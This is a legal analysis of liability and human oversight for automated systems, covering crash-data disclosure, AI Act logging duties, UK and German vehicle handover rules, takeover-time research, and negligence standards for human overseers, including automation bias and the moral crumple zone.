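Redactions in Tesla's crash reports hide the details that would identify the oversight stage. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two Teslas that stopped in live motorway lanes in Florida and Arizona in October 2025. Other vehicles struck them, and both drivers died. Tesla's reports confirm that driver assistance was engaged, but a reader can't tell whether the driver or the system stopped the car. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes another fatal crash in which Tesla confirmed engagement but the details were redacted.

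Tesla has some legal basis for withholding its crash narratives. An NHTSA spokesperson told Business Insider that the company had claimed confidentiality, and that the Vehicle Safety Act explicitly restricts what the agency can release. A description of how the software reacted could also help a competitor. That risk is a better reason to withhold some sentences than whole narratives, and NHTSA asks companies in its order to mark only the specific information that is confidential. Tesla has since published all 17 narratives about its autonomous "Robotaxi" crashes, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes*, which concluded that the system was not at fault in most of them.

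### Who has to produce the records

A court can order the disclosure of a report even if redaction keeps it from the public. In the United States, each side in a lawsuit can demand relevant records from the other through discovery, and the judge can restrict who reads the trade secrets in them. English courts have a similar procedure, which includes documents that hurt the case of the party producing them. In many continental European systems, a claimant has traditionally had to identify a specific document and show a right to see it, which is difficult for someone who doesn't know what the log contains.

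Article 9 of the 2024 Product Liability Directive makes it easier to prove which stage was in force. Once the claimant has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, the defendant must disclose the relevant evidence at its disposal, as far as necessary and proportionate. The court can require this evidence in an easily understandable form and protect trade secrets. A defendant that needs evidence to answer the claim can obtain it from the claimant on similar terms.

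Article 10 contains the presumptions that ease the claimant's burden of proof, all of which the defendant can rebut:

- The court presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, if the product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.
- It presumes that a proven defect caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect.
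- It presumes a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but, despite disclosure, faces excessive difficulty in proving them, especially because of technical complexity.

None of these presumptions establishes which oversight stage was in force. If the developer of the clinic's system refused to hand over its log, the court would presume that the system was defective, and the patient might win without anyone finding out whether the pharmacist was at work. The question would arise again if the developer asked the clinic to contribute to the damages. The two articles also don't apply to a national-law claim against the clinic for careless supervision. The European Commission proposed disclosure rules for such claims in an AI Liability Directive but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

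Full disclosure may not be enough to prove a defect. Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues (2022), in *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI*, worked through cases involving cleaning robots, delivery drones and robots in education. They found that even if the defendant cooperated and provided the documentation, training data and logs, an expert could have great difficulty tracing the harm to a fault or defect in an opaque and unpredictable system. The oversight stage should be easier to prove, since a time stamp and a rota may show which stage was in force without anyone having to explain why the system made its mistake.

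### Who has to keep a log

Disclosure is of little use if nobody kept a record. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers, respectively, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period.

These duties leave three gaps for a court trying to establish the oversight stage. Article 12 specifically requires a record of the people who verified a result only for certain systems that identify people remotely by their biometric features. Other high-risk systems need logs that help to identify risks and monitor operation, which may or may not include each approval. If the developer hosts the system, the clinic may not control any logs. Both companies could also lawfully delete their logs after six months, while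 a victim generally has three years to sue under the Product Liability Directive, so the evidence could be gone before the patient sues.

As adopted in 2024, the AI Act applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In its Digital Omnibus of November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A court should check which version of the Act was in force on the day of the harm before it treats a missing log as a breach.

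The technical details were also unsettled in April 2026, when the standard on logging and human oversight was still a confidential draft. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed the Act that month, concludes that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the Act's essential requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. If this is right, a developer that can't reconstruct what its agent did may have breached safety requirements, as well as lacking proof of what happened. The recitals of the Product Liability Directive similarly give a product without legally required logging as an example of a breach that triggers the presumption of a defect.

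The AI Act mostly leaves vehicles to separate rules. Under one of these, section 63a of Germany's Road Traffic Act, a car with a highly or fully automated driving function must store the time and position whenever control passes between the driver and the system, and whenever the system asks the driver to take over or develops a technical fault. After an accident, the car's keeper must arrange for people with a legal claim to receive the data if they need it. The retention period is six months, or three years if the car was in an accident.

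Such a record would show who was in control, though not whether the driver was alert enough to take over. It could also matter in a dispute over who must prove immunity under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act. But the German duty doesn't cover Level 2 systems, so it would not have applied to a car like the one in Katy.

### When the records are missing

Common-law courts can draw an adverse inference, that is, assume that missing evidence would have hurt the party responsible for its absence. In *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a goldsmith kept the stones from a jewel that a chimney sweep's boy had found. The judge told the jury to assume the stones were of the finest quality unless the goldsmith produced them.

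US federal courts are more cautious about lost electronic records. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies when information that a party should have preserved for a lawsuit is permanently lost because the party failed to take reasonable steps to keep it. The court may presume that the information was unfavourable to that party only if the party intended to deprive the other side of it. If the party was only careless, the court can take milder measures to repair the other side's disadvantage. State courts have their own rules, some of which are less demanding. A clinic whose system automatically erased September's log before anyone complained would probably avoid the presumption in federal court, but it might not if a manager deleted the log after a letter from the patient's lawyer.

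Rule 37(e) also applies only to information that a party has lost, not to records that nobody made. English law can go further. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet* (2010), an employer had failed to measure the noise its crew were exposed to. The Court of Appeal held that a defendant whose breach of duty makes it difficult for the claimant to produce evidence risks adverse findings of fact. By the same reasoning, a court might infer that nobody reviewed a renewal if the clinic had a duty to log reviews and failed to do so. The inference is harder to justify if no law, contract or professional standard required the log.

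Which finding would be adverse can depend on the patient's claim. If the patient accuses the pharmacist of carelessness, the damaging finding is that the pharmacist was on duty and could have stopped the renewal, but if the claim is that the clinic left the queue unattended, it is that nobody was there. The patient can usually plead both claims in the alternative, but a court can't infer both facts about the same hour. It needs other evidence, such as a log-in or a colleague's testimony, to choose between them.

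### When the defendant holds the log

The company that holds the log often has the most to gain from a particular reading of it. A developer benefits if a human had taken over, and a deployer benefits if the software did something that no human could have prevented. Either can mislead a court without falsifying anything, by choosing which data to release first and what to call them.

In Katy, Tesla's account of the pedal held up. Covering Katy, a local news site, points out that the NTSB's findings matched what Tesla had made public four days after the crash. Tesla was a party to the NTSB's investigation, but so was the sheriff's office, and the security footage came from outside the car. The published data still don't explain the steering, so the family has good reason to want the full record. Techdirt's *Elon Says Teslas Drive Themselves* (2025) accuses Tesla of trying to hide crash data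 from the court in *Benavides*.

A court can reduce the conflict by ordering the company to hand over the raw data with an explanation of each field, and by letting an expert for the other side extract a copy. Deployers can prepare by copying each log entry to an independent custodian as the system writes it. Some logs store a digital fingerprint of each entry in the next one, so that later changes can be detected. The fingerprints don't prove that the original entry was true or that the system recorded everything. To establish either, the court needs evidence that the defendant didn't create, such as camera footage, phone records or data from another organisation's computer system.

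### What the clinic would need

The patient's lawyer should ask both the clinic and the developer to preserve their records as soon as the injury is discovered. If only the AI Act's six-month minimum applies, they could delete the log of the 28 September renewal as early as 28 March.

| Record | Likely holder | What it could establish |
|---|---|---|
| Log of this renewal, with the original time stamps | Developer | When the system proposed and released it, and whether the pharmacist received a notice |
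| Record of items opened and stopped that day | Developer or clinic | Whether anyone looked at it, and whether the stop function worked |
| History of the settings, with the names of those who changed them | Developer or clinic | Whether the one-hour delay was really active on 28 September |
| Software version and release notes | Developer | Whether an update had shortened or bypassed the hour |
| Rota, leave records, log-ins and arrangements for cover | Clinic | Whether the pharmacist or a substitute could have stopped it |
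| Number of renewals waiting during that hour | Developer or clinic | How much time there was for each one |
| Clinic policy, contract with the developer and pharmacy rules | Clinic, developer and regulator | The stated and required oversight |
| Record of when the patient received the medicine | Dispensing pharmacy | An independent check on the clinic's dates |
| Results of the 5% checks from October | Clinic | Whether the clinic found the mistake before 10 October |
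| Early statements from the pharmacist and manager | Investigator | Instructions and habits that do not appear in any record |

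## Harm during a handover between machine and human

When a system hands control to a person, even a complete log may not be enough to determine who was responsible, because for several seconds either of them could have prevented the harm. The usual names for oversight stages don't describe this period well. Someone who reads a book while the car drives itself can take the wheel, but isn't monitoring the road. 39 Essex Chambers' commentary *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024* points out that a person who hasn't been driving is less aware of the situation and less able to retake control safely.

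The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* contains the fullest statutory rules on when responsibility passes. Its handover rules determine whether the person in the driving seat has committed a criminal offence, not who compensates the victim. The vehicle's insurer usually pays the victim first, under a separate 2018 statute. A civil court might use the handover rules as a guide to what a reasonable driver would have done, but they don't prevent the victim from suing the driver for negligence.

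The rules were also not yet in force in June 2026, the date of the official revised text. The government can't authorise any vehicle under the Act until Parliament approves a statement of safety principles. This was still a draft in September, when the transport technology association ITS UK commented on it in *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026) reported in July that much of the Act still depended on secondary legislation, although the permit scheme for automated taxi and bus services had started in May.

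### Who is immune, and from what

Under section 46, a person is the "user-in-charge" of a vehicle if three conditions are met:

- the government has authorised the vehicle to drive itself with such a user on board;
- the self-driving feature is engaged;
- the person is in the vehicle and in a position to control it, but isn't controlling it.

Michael Butler, the driver in the Katy crash, would not have met the first condition, because the Act allows authorisation only for vehicles that can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring the road. He would probably have failed the third condition too, since pressing the accelerator controls the vehicle's motion.

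Section 47 gives the user-in-charge immunity from offences that arise from how the vehicle is driven, including its use of signals and lights. The *Explanatory Notes to the Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024) justify the immunity on the basis that the government will have authorised the vehicle because it can drive without human monitoring. They add that many traffic offences are strict liability, so without the immunity a user could be guilty of speeding without having done anything wrong.

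The immunity doesn't cover the user's own condition or qualifications, so a drunk or unlicensed user still commits an offence. It also doesn't cover unpaid tolls, bad parking once the user has chosen to leave the vehicle, or driving outside the authorised area after the user has knowingly had the equipment tampered with. For other purposes, section 49 treats the user-in-charge as the driver. A user who climbs into the back seat keeps that status until somebody else takes charge or the feature is off.

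### The transition demand

A vehicle that can drive itself for only part of a journey has to hand control back at some point. Section 7 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* calls its request a "transition demand" and the time allowed for a response the "transition period". The government must set requirements designed to ensure, as far as reasonably practicable, that:

- anyone who might legally be the user-in-charge can perceive the demand, including users with disabilities;
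- the period is long enough for the user to prepare to take control and then take it;
- the vehicle keeps driving safely and legally throughout the period;
- the vehicle gives another signal when the period ends;
- the vehicle deals safely with a user who hasn't taken control by then.

The section doesn't set the period's length in seconds. Under section 48(1), the user loses the immunity for acts after the period ends, if the vehicle issued the demand as required. But under section 48(2), the user keeps the immunity if the act results from the vehicle not dealing safely with the user's failure to respond, in breach of the last requirement on the list.

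Suppose a car on a motorway issues a valid demand at 0 seconds and allows 10 seconds. The user is reading and doesn't respond.

| Time of the act | What happens | Is the user immune? |
|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds | The car moves into the path of a motorcycle | Yes, because the user is still in charge and the period is still running |
| 12 seconds | The car stops in slow traffic, as its authorisation requires, and blocks the lane | No, because the period has ended |
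| 12 seconds | The car doesn't slow down as required and hits the queue ahead | Yes, because the act results from the car's failure to deal safely with the missing response |

After the user loses immunity at 12 seconds, the prosecution still has to show that what the user did, or failed to do, amounts to an offence. Section 49 prevents a court from treating the vehicle's behaviour as the user's when the user didn't cause it. Sitting still through a ten-second alarm may well be careless driving, but if the user had a stroke at 3 seconds, carelessness would be hard to prove.

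In the two cases at 12 seconds, the user's immunity depends on requirements that the government has yet to write. If the car only has to start braking when the period ends, a car that brakes on time and still hits the queue has complied, and the user isn't immune. If the car has to avoid any collision that a careful driver would have avoided, the same crash may be a breach, and the user would then be immune.

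### Harm that began before control passed

A person who takes the wheel immediately stops being the user-in-charge, because the third condition in section 46 no longer holds. Section 47(3) protects that person from the consequences of what the vehicle did before they took over. If the car swerves, the driver grabs the wheel a second later and the car hits a van a second after that, the driver is immune unless the collision also results from their driving below the standard of a careful and competent driver in the circumstances.

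Read literally, section 48(1) can remove the immunity of a driver who took back control in time. Suppose the car swerves 8 seconds after a valid demand, the driver takes over at 9 seconds, within the time allowed, and the collision follows at 11. On that reading, the driver loses the immunity because the act takes place after a valid demand and after the end of the period, and the text doesn't limit the exception to people who failed to respond. A court would probably try to avoid this result, since the *Explanatory Notes* describe the exception as making drivers responsible for not taking back control, and this driver did take it back.

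### Who has to prove what

Section 51 puts most of the burden of proof on the user. Anyone who relies on the immunity in a criminal trial must prove that they were the user-in-charge at the time and that the exception for expired demands doesn't apply. In English law, a defendant normally has to prove such things only to the civil standard.

A user who blames the vehicle's behaviour after the period ended has a lighter burden. They only have to produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. It is a little odd that a driver has to prove a claim that no alarm sounded, but not a claim that the car failed to slow down after they ignored the alarm.

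In both cases the best evidence is the vehicle's record of the demand, the response and when each occurred. The Act allows the government to make companies collect and share this data, and mentions public authorities, manufacturers and insurers as possible recipients. It doesn't mention the accused driver, who may have to obtain the record through the prosecution or a court order.

### When the user doesn't know that the rules have changed

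The government can suspend a vehicle's authorisation, for instance after a serious incident. The suspension takes effect when the government notifies the company responsible for the vehicle, unless the notice gives a later time. From then on nobody can be the user-in-charge, and the person in the driving seat is an ordinary driver, even if the vehicle is travelling at 70 mph and they are watching a film.

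Section 51(4) and (5) cover people who do not know that an authorisation has been suspended or withdrawn, or that its conditions have changed. If they could not reasonably be expected to know, the immunity applies as if the change had not happened. The government must also set requirements that make unknowing use less likely, and the *Explanatory Notes* suggest switching the feature off remotely.

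This principle would be useful well beyond cars. Suppose an update to the clinic's system had shortened the pharmacist's hour to ten minutes without notice. By analogy, a court would judge the pharmacist as someone who still had reason to expect an hour, and would treat the failure to pass on the change as the developer's or the clinic's.

### How long people need

Whether a ten-second period is fair depends on how quickly people can take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on cars that drive themselves but need a human fallback. It measures takeover time from the car's request to the driver's first conscious input, which researchers usually define as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10%.

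An earlier analysis of 520 cases from the literature found that drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds to take control, though the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In 1,143 cases that four manufacturers reported from real cars, the average was only 1.14 seconds. These drivers may have been quicker because they were testing the cars and expected problems, so their times are a poor guide to how quickly someone who has been watching a film would take control.

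Traffic and distraction both affect how long drivers need to take over. In one experiment, young drivers with nothing else to do took 2.58 seconds on average in light traffic and 3.52 in heavy traffic. Another found that drivers who had been reading took 3.61 seconds if they were young and 4.33 if they were old, although the first experiment found no significant difference by age. A minority of drivers need much longer than the average, so Liang and colleagues warn against basing the handover period on the mean.

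A driver may start steering before understanding the traffic. Researchers have often tested giving drivers 7 seconds to take over, but drivers in one study still had low awareness of their situation with that much time, and researchers in another doubted that it would be enough for most drivers on real roads. The studies in the review recommend between 5 and 15 seconds. On average, they allow 6 seconds on top of a takeover time of 2.65 seconds, or nearly 9 seconds in total.

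Ten seconds would satisfy ten of the eleven recommendations that the review lists as examples. That is a defensible period for a driver who is awake and in the seat, though it is too short for some. Section 48(1) has no exception for a driver who tried their best but needed 13 seconds, so the fairness of the British rule will depend on whether the government sets the period for slow drivers or for average ones.

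A law that gave drivers a full minute wouldn't solve the problem either, because people take longer to respond when they have more time, and may dismiss a very early request as a false alarm. Older people in one study preferred 45 seconds to 15, while another study concluded that 10 seconds was enough for a safe and efficient takeover. Liang and colleagues propose that the car predict how long its driver needs and add a margin. This could suit drivers better, but a court would then have to examine the prediction as well as the driver's response. Liang and colleagues expect manufacturers to blame drivers who don't respond within a generous period, and drivers to reply that the extra time made them complacent.

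The evidence also shows that the Act gives users a bad incentive to delay taking over. Suppose two users receive the same demand to take over. One takes the wheel after 3 seconds, before understanding the traffic, and makes a mistake at 6. The other keeps reading until 9 seconds. At 6 seconds the quick user is already an ordinary driver and can commit a driving offence, while the slow one is still immune. A court could soften this by considering how recently the quick user had taken over, because section 47(3) refers to what a careful driver would do "in the circumstances". But that subsection only helps if the harm results from something the vehicle did before the takeover.

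### The UN rule and the German duty

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the conditions for approving automated lane-keeping systems on motorway-type roads. The system must keep driving after a transition demand and make the warning more insistent within 4 seconds. If the driver doesn't respond by switching the system off, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", usually a controlled stop, no earlier than 10 seconds after the demand. In a severe failure, the manoeuvre can begin at once.

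This ten-second rule limits how soon the car can give up waiting. It doesn't determine when the driver becomes liable, which the regulation leaves to national law. The regulation also reduces the risk that nobody is able to respond:

- The car must have at least two signs from the last 30 seconds that the driver is available, such as blinking or a deliberate movement of the head.
- Without them it must warn the driver immediately, and issue a transition demand if the warning lasts 15 seconds.
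- If the system knows in advance that it will have to hand over, for example at a motorway exit, it must ask early enough to stop before that point if nobody answers.

Germany's road traffic statute, the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)* (1909), has regulated the driver's duties during a handover since 2017. The driver may turn away from the road while the system is driving, but must stay alert enough to respond. Section 1b requires the driver to retake control "unverzüglich", which German lawyers understand as without culpable delay, when the system requests it or when the driver recognises, or should recognise from obvious circumstances, that the conditions for using the system no longer exist. The car must warn the driver early enough to leave sufficient time to take over.

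| | UK Act | German statute | UN Regulation 157 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it governs | The user's criminal liability | The driver's duties | Approval of the vehicle |
| Time to respond | Long enough to prepare and take over; no number | Without culpable delay | At least 10 seconds before the stopping manoeuvre, except in a severe failure |
| An obvious problem but no demand | The immunity continues | The driver must take over | The system should have issued a demand |
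| No response to a demand | The immunity ends, unless the vehicle then fails to cope safely | The driver is in breach if the delay is culpable | The car must bring itself to a stop |

The German standard depends on how quickly the particular driver should have responded, so it can excuse a driver who needed 13 seconds and blame an alert driver who wasted 8. That makes it harder for a court to apply than the British rule, which requires only a valid demand and a measure of the time elapsed. The German duty also has a more direct effect on who pays, because section 18 of the same statute makes the driver liable for damage unless the driver was not at fault.

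German and British law differ most when the system should have asked the human to take over but didn't. Suppose thick fog comes down and the car drives on. A German driver who notices the fog must take over if it is obvious that the system isn't meant for such weather. A British user-in-charge could keep reading without losing the immunity. The German rule adds the driver's common sense as a second safeguard, but it also lets the manufacturer argue that the driver should have noticed the fog, even though the law allowed the driver to look away.

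In June 2026, UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that a UN forum had approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. In its response, *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the motoring federation FIA argued that responsibility should not pass to the user while the system is driving. The British rule departs from this principle after the transition period, when the user has lost the immunity but the car is still bringing itself to a stop. The justification must be that the user had a fair chance to take over, so it matters a great deal whether the demand was valid.

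### Software agents that stop and ask

None of these rules covers an AI agent that stops in the middle of an office task and sends a person a request for instructions. If an unanswered request never shifted responsibility to that person, an employee whose job was to answer such requests could avoid blame by ignoring them. If it always did, a company could make an employee responsible for almost anything by having the agent send a message while the employee was asleep.

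The closest legal model is the German regime for driverless vehicles, also in the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)*. A vehicle that could continue only by breaking a traffic rule must enter a safe state, usually at a standstill with its hazard lights on. It then proposes a manoeuvre to a remote human supervisor and sends the data needed to judge it. The supervisor has to approve the manoeuvre only if the data make a judgement possible and the manoeuvre doesn't endanger traffic. The vehicle needs this approval to carry out the manoeuvre, and if the connection fails, it again enters a safe state.

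Most software agents could follow the same rule more easily than a car, because they can wait without blocking a road. Suppose an agent is merging two customer databases, finds conflicting records and asks the engineer on call which one to keep. If it waits and the engineer never answers, the only harm is the delay, and the engineer may be at fault for that. If it waits ten minutes and then deletes one of the records, the deletion is the agent's act, and whoever made the agent treat silence as permission is mainly responsible.

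But waiting can cause harm. If the agent took the old database offline before it asked, the company loses orders every hour until someone answers. The UN rule for planned handovers suggests that the agent should ask while it can still leave everything in a safe state if nobody replies. If it asks too late, its design is a cause of the loss, though the engineer's slow reply may be another.

Taken together, the vehicle rules suggest that an unanswered request should shift responsibility to the person asked only if:

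- the request reached someone who had a duty to answer it, at a time when that person was supposed to be available;
- it contained enough information for a decision;
- it allowed enough time, given the person's other work;
- the agent acted safely while it waited and after the time ran out.

Even then, responsibility shifts only for the consequences of not answering, not for a new mistake the agent makes afterwards, just as section 48(2) protects the user whose car fails to cope. The ten-second figure doesn't apply to agents, because it comes from studies of people sitting at the wheel, and the UN regulation requires the car to keep checking that the driver is available. An agent that emails a manager usually has no information about whether the manager is at work. It could ask for an acknowledgement and, if none comes, contact a substitute.

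The clinic's arrangement in September would fail the last of these conditions, because if the pharmacist did not respond, the system carried out the act that the pharmacist was there to check. On this reasoning, the pharmacist's silence on 28 September did not by itself transfer responsibility for the renewal from the clinic and the developer, even if the notice arrived and the hour was long enough. The pharmacist could still be personally at fault for seeing the mistake and not acting on it, or for failing to look when there was a duty to do so.

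## Judging the human who was supposed to be watching

A pharmacist who let a wrong renewal go out isn't automatically liable for the harm. The patient has to prove that the pharmacist took less care than a reasonable pharmacist would have taken with the same queue, screen and hour to act. The clinic is vicariously liable only if the pharmacist, its employee, was at fault.

### When is an overseer careless?

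A court can start with what the overseer had to work with:

- Information: did the screen show what was wrong, or could the overseer have looked it up?
- Time: how long was there for this act, given everything else that needed checking?
- Training: did the overseer know how the system tends to fail?
- Authority: could the overseer stop the act without asking a manager or getting into trouble for the delay?
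- Means: did the stop function work?

If one of these was missing, a reasonable person in the same position might well have failed too. Training is a partial exception. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), the English Court of Appeal held a learner driver to the standard of a competent driver. So an overseer who takes on a skilled job usually can't plead inexperience, although a beginner who asks a senior colleague for help may have done enough.

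If nothing was missing, the court asks whether a reasonable person would have stopped the act. Chiodo and colleagues cite a similar list of conditions for effective oversight, which also requires the overseer to have intentions that fit the purpose of the oversight and the self-control to act on their own judgement. Both depend largely on the overseer, so a failure in either is easier to call careless than a failure to press a button that didn't work.

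American courts sometimes weigh precautions with a formula from Judge Learned Hand. A person is negligent for omitting a precaution if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. Htin points out in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that B can be impossibly high for an overseer. If a hospital buys a system because it detects patterns in scans that no doctor can see, the doctor can't verify its findings however long they look. The doctor is then not negligent under the formula, but the developer may be, since it could perhaps have made the system flag uncertain cases.

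In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), by contrast, the humans had the time and means to check the AI's output. Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer, used ChatGPT to research a passenger's injury claim against an airline, and it supplied court decisions that didn't exist. A colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the filing without reading the decisions. Either lawyer could have looked for them in a legal database within minutes, and the two could have waited to file until they had. Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, but that isn't an independent check. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

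The fine was a sanction under a court rule that requires lawyers to make a reasonable inquiry before they sign, not damages for negligence. The judge also found bad faith, partly because the lawyers had stood by the cases after the airline couldn't find them. Still, LoDuca was in a similar position to an overseer who approves a machine's work without checking it. Others take a signature to mean that somebody has checked the content, and a person who had the time and means to check can't easily blame the tool.

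### Why people miss the mistakes of a reliable machine

Monitoring a machine is harder than checking a brief, because most of the time there is nothing to find. Htin describes two effects. One is automation bias. In a 2016 experiment with a simulated fire, every participant followed a guide robot instead of using a clearly marked exit, including those who had seen the robot malfunction earlier. The other is "vigilance decrement", in which people get worse at noticing rare problems the longer they watch passively. A more reliable system can make this worse, since it gives the overseer less to do.

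Htin's main example is Sriwijaya Air Flight 182, which crashed into the sea minutes after leaving Jakarta in January 2021, killing all 62 people on board. The autothrottle, which sets the engines' power, had malfunctioned. Htin says the pilots trusted the automation, failed to monitor the engine instruments for several minutes, and could not recover from the dive when the autopilot disengaged. Htin also uses the crash to argue for training in specific symptoms of failure, such as uneven engine thrust. A court would have to separate the pilots' inattention, which is their own conduct, from any lack of practice with uneven thrust, which concerns the airline's training.

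Htin concludes that the law can't require operators to intervene when they are least able to. That goes a little too far. Negligence depends on how people should behave, so research on how they tend to behave doesn't settle it. Drivers, for example, can't defend texting at the wheel by proving that it is common. But some lapses, such as reacting slowly after hours of uneventful monitoring, are hard to prevent by willpower. Even a reasonable overseer would sometimes have such a lapse, so a court that ignores this is applying a standard nobody meets.

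An overseer who invokes automation bias has to prove it, as does a claimant who accuses the deployer of causing it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, explain why this is difficult. A single wrong decision rarely shows bias, because psychologists usually need many decisions to detect it, and re-creating the working conditions in an experiment would be slow and expensive. They expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the training materials and check the time stamps for signs of inattention. An expert also needs to know what the correct decision was, which is easy to establish when a prescription contradicts the patient's record but harder when the parties disagree about what would have been fair in a hiring decision.

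### The moral crumple zone

In a 2019 paper, the researcher Madeleine Elish called the human in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in an automated system, the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it, even if that person had little control over what happened.

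A common example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. An Uber employee sat at the wheel to take over if the automated driving system made a mistake. Chiodo and colleagues take this sequence from the official investigation:

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 | The driver began looking down, allegedly at a phone |
| 5.6 | The system first detected the pedestrian, who was crossing away from a crosswalk |
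| 5.6 to 1.5 | It classified the pedestrian as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other", because its programming didn't cover jaywalkers |
| 1.5 | It predicted a collision |
| 0.2 | It warned the driver for the first time |
| 0.02 | The driver took the wheel |

The warning came too late for anyone to respond. But the driver's job was to watch the road without waiting for a warning, and an attentive driver might have seen the pedestrian in time. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes, and attention tends to fade when a driver has nothing to do but watch. Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide and did not charge Uber. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

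Htin notes that Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family, so Chiodo and colleagues overstate the case when they write that the law failed to hold the company accountable in any way. A settlement isn't a finding of fault, but it does mean that Uber, rather than the overseer, compensated the family. The overseer served as a crumple zone mainly for the criminal charge and the publicity.

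The pattern may extend beyond one crash. *AI Liability in Europe*, by Botero Arcila, cites research that American courts tend to hold the human in the loop liable for harm from automated systems, and a European expert group's view that national laws tend to assume the person at the front end is in full control. Botero Arcila objects that liability is supposed to give those who can prevent harm a reason to take care. Holding a person liable for harm they couldn't have prevented has no useful effect on them and leaves the company with less reason to fix the system.

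A person who can never be blamed arguably has less reason to pay attention. There is some support for this in psychology, as Laux and Ruschemeier list the user's accountability for the outcome among the factors that affect automation bias. A driver who knows that a crash could lead to prison may put the phone away. But accountability doesn't give the driver a longer warning or slow down a queue.

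The two arguments are compatible if courts hold overseers responsible only for what was within their power. Chiodo and colleagues come close to this position. They oppose making the human a scapegoat but make an exception for malice and serious negligence, and even then they expect designers to build in safeguards against a careless operator. The Uber driver could fall under that exception if the allegation about the phone is true. Ordinary carelessness is harder to place. Existing negligence law doesn't excuse it, and excusing it could also cost victims their vicarious claim against the employer. (Some proposals would go further and shift liability to people outside the loop.)

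### What the EU AI Act requires of the provider and the deployer

If overseers are responsible only for what they can control, somebody else has to make oversight possible. The EU AI Act divides this duty for high-risk systems between two companies. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the consolidated text of the provision, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to the task must be able to:

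- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- stop the system safely.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and to give them the support they need. The deployer must also monitor the system and suspend its use if it has reason to think that following the instructions may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Neither article places a duty on the overseer personally. The overseer's obligations still come from negligence law, the employment contract and professional rules.

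Laux and Ruschemeier criticise this split because it doesn't match the causes of automation bias. The Act mentions the bias only in the article addressed to providers, who control the interface and the instructions. But tiredness, workload, task difficulty and the social environment also contribute, and these depend largely on the deployer. A provider may be tempted to comply by adding a warning about automation bias to the manual, which does little for someone who has to approve forty files a minute.

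They propose reading the two articles together, so that the "necessary" training and support in Article 26 include measures against automation bias. The wording allows this reading, which would make a deployer answerable for giving its overseers an impossible workload. A deployer could reply that Article 26's duties on staff and training leave it free to organise its own resources. But the article describes that freedom as being for the purpose of carrying out the oversight measures the provider has indicated, so a court could decide that a deployer may choose how to support its overseers but must still support them.

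A provider that fears a fine for automation bias may also overcorrect by designing the system to make overseers suspicious of it, and they may then reject correct outputs. Those mistakes would harm the deployer and the people affected. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) raises the more basic problem that the Act's approach to oversight is ill-suited to agents meant to work largely without people, and that many agents don't count as high-risk in the first place.

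None of these duties applies yet. The postponement the Commission proposed in 2025 became law on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties were due to take effect, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reported. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in regulated products. For medical devices and some other products, the EU can also limit how far the Act applies where the sector's own law has similar AI requirements.

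If the clinic's system is high-risk because it forms part of a medical device, Articles 14 and 26 would not yet apply at a renewal in September 2027. A court could still treat them as evidence of what careful companies do, though a defendant would answer that the legislator deliberately gave companies more time.

### Three kinds of human involvement

The Act doesn't specify how the human should take part in a decision. Chiodo and colleagues have a formal model of the possibilities, which treats the AI system as a program that can pause to consult an outside source. Computer scientists call such a source an oracle, and here the oracle is a person. A consultation is a "real query" only if the person's answer can change which outputs remain possible. The power to stop the program doesn't count. This gives three types:

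- Trivial monitoring: the program makes no real queries. The same input leads to the same output whoever is watching, unless that person stops the program.
- Endpoint action: the program makes exactly one real query, at the end, and the person's answer becomes the output.
- Involved interaction: the program makes more than one real query, possibly without any fixed limit, and continues its work after each answer.

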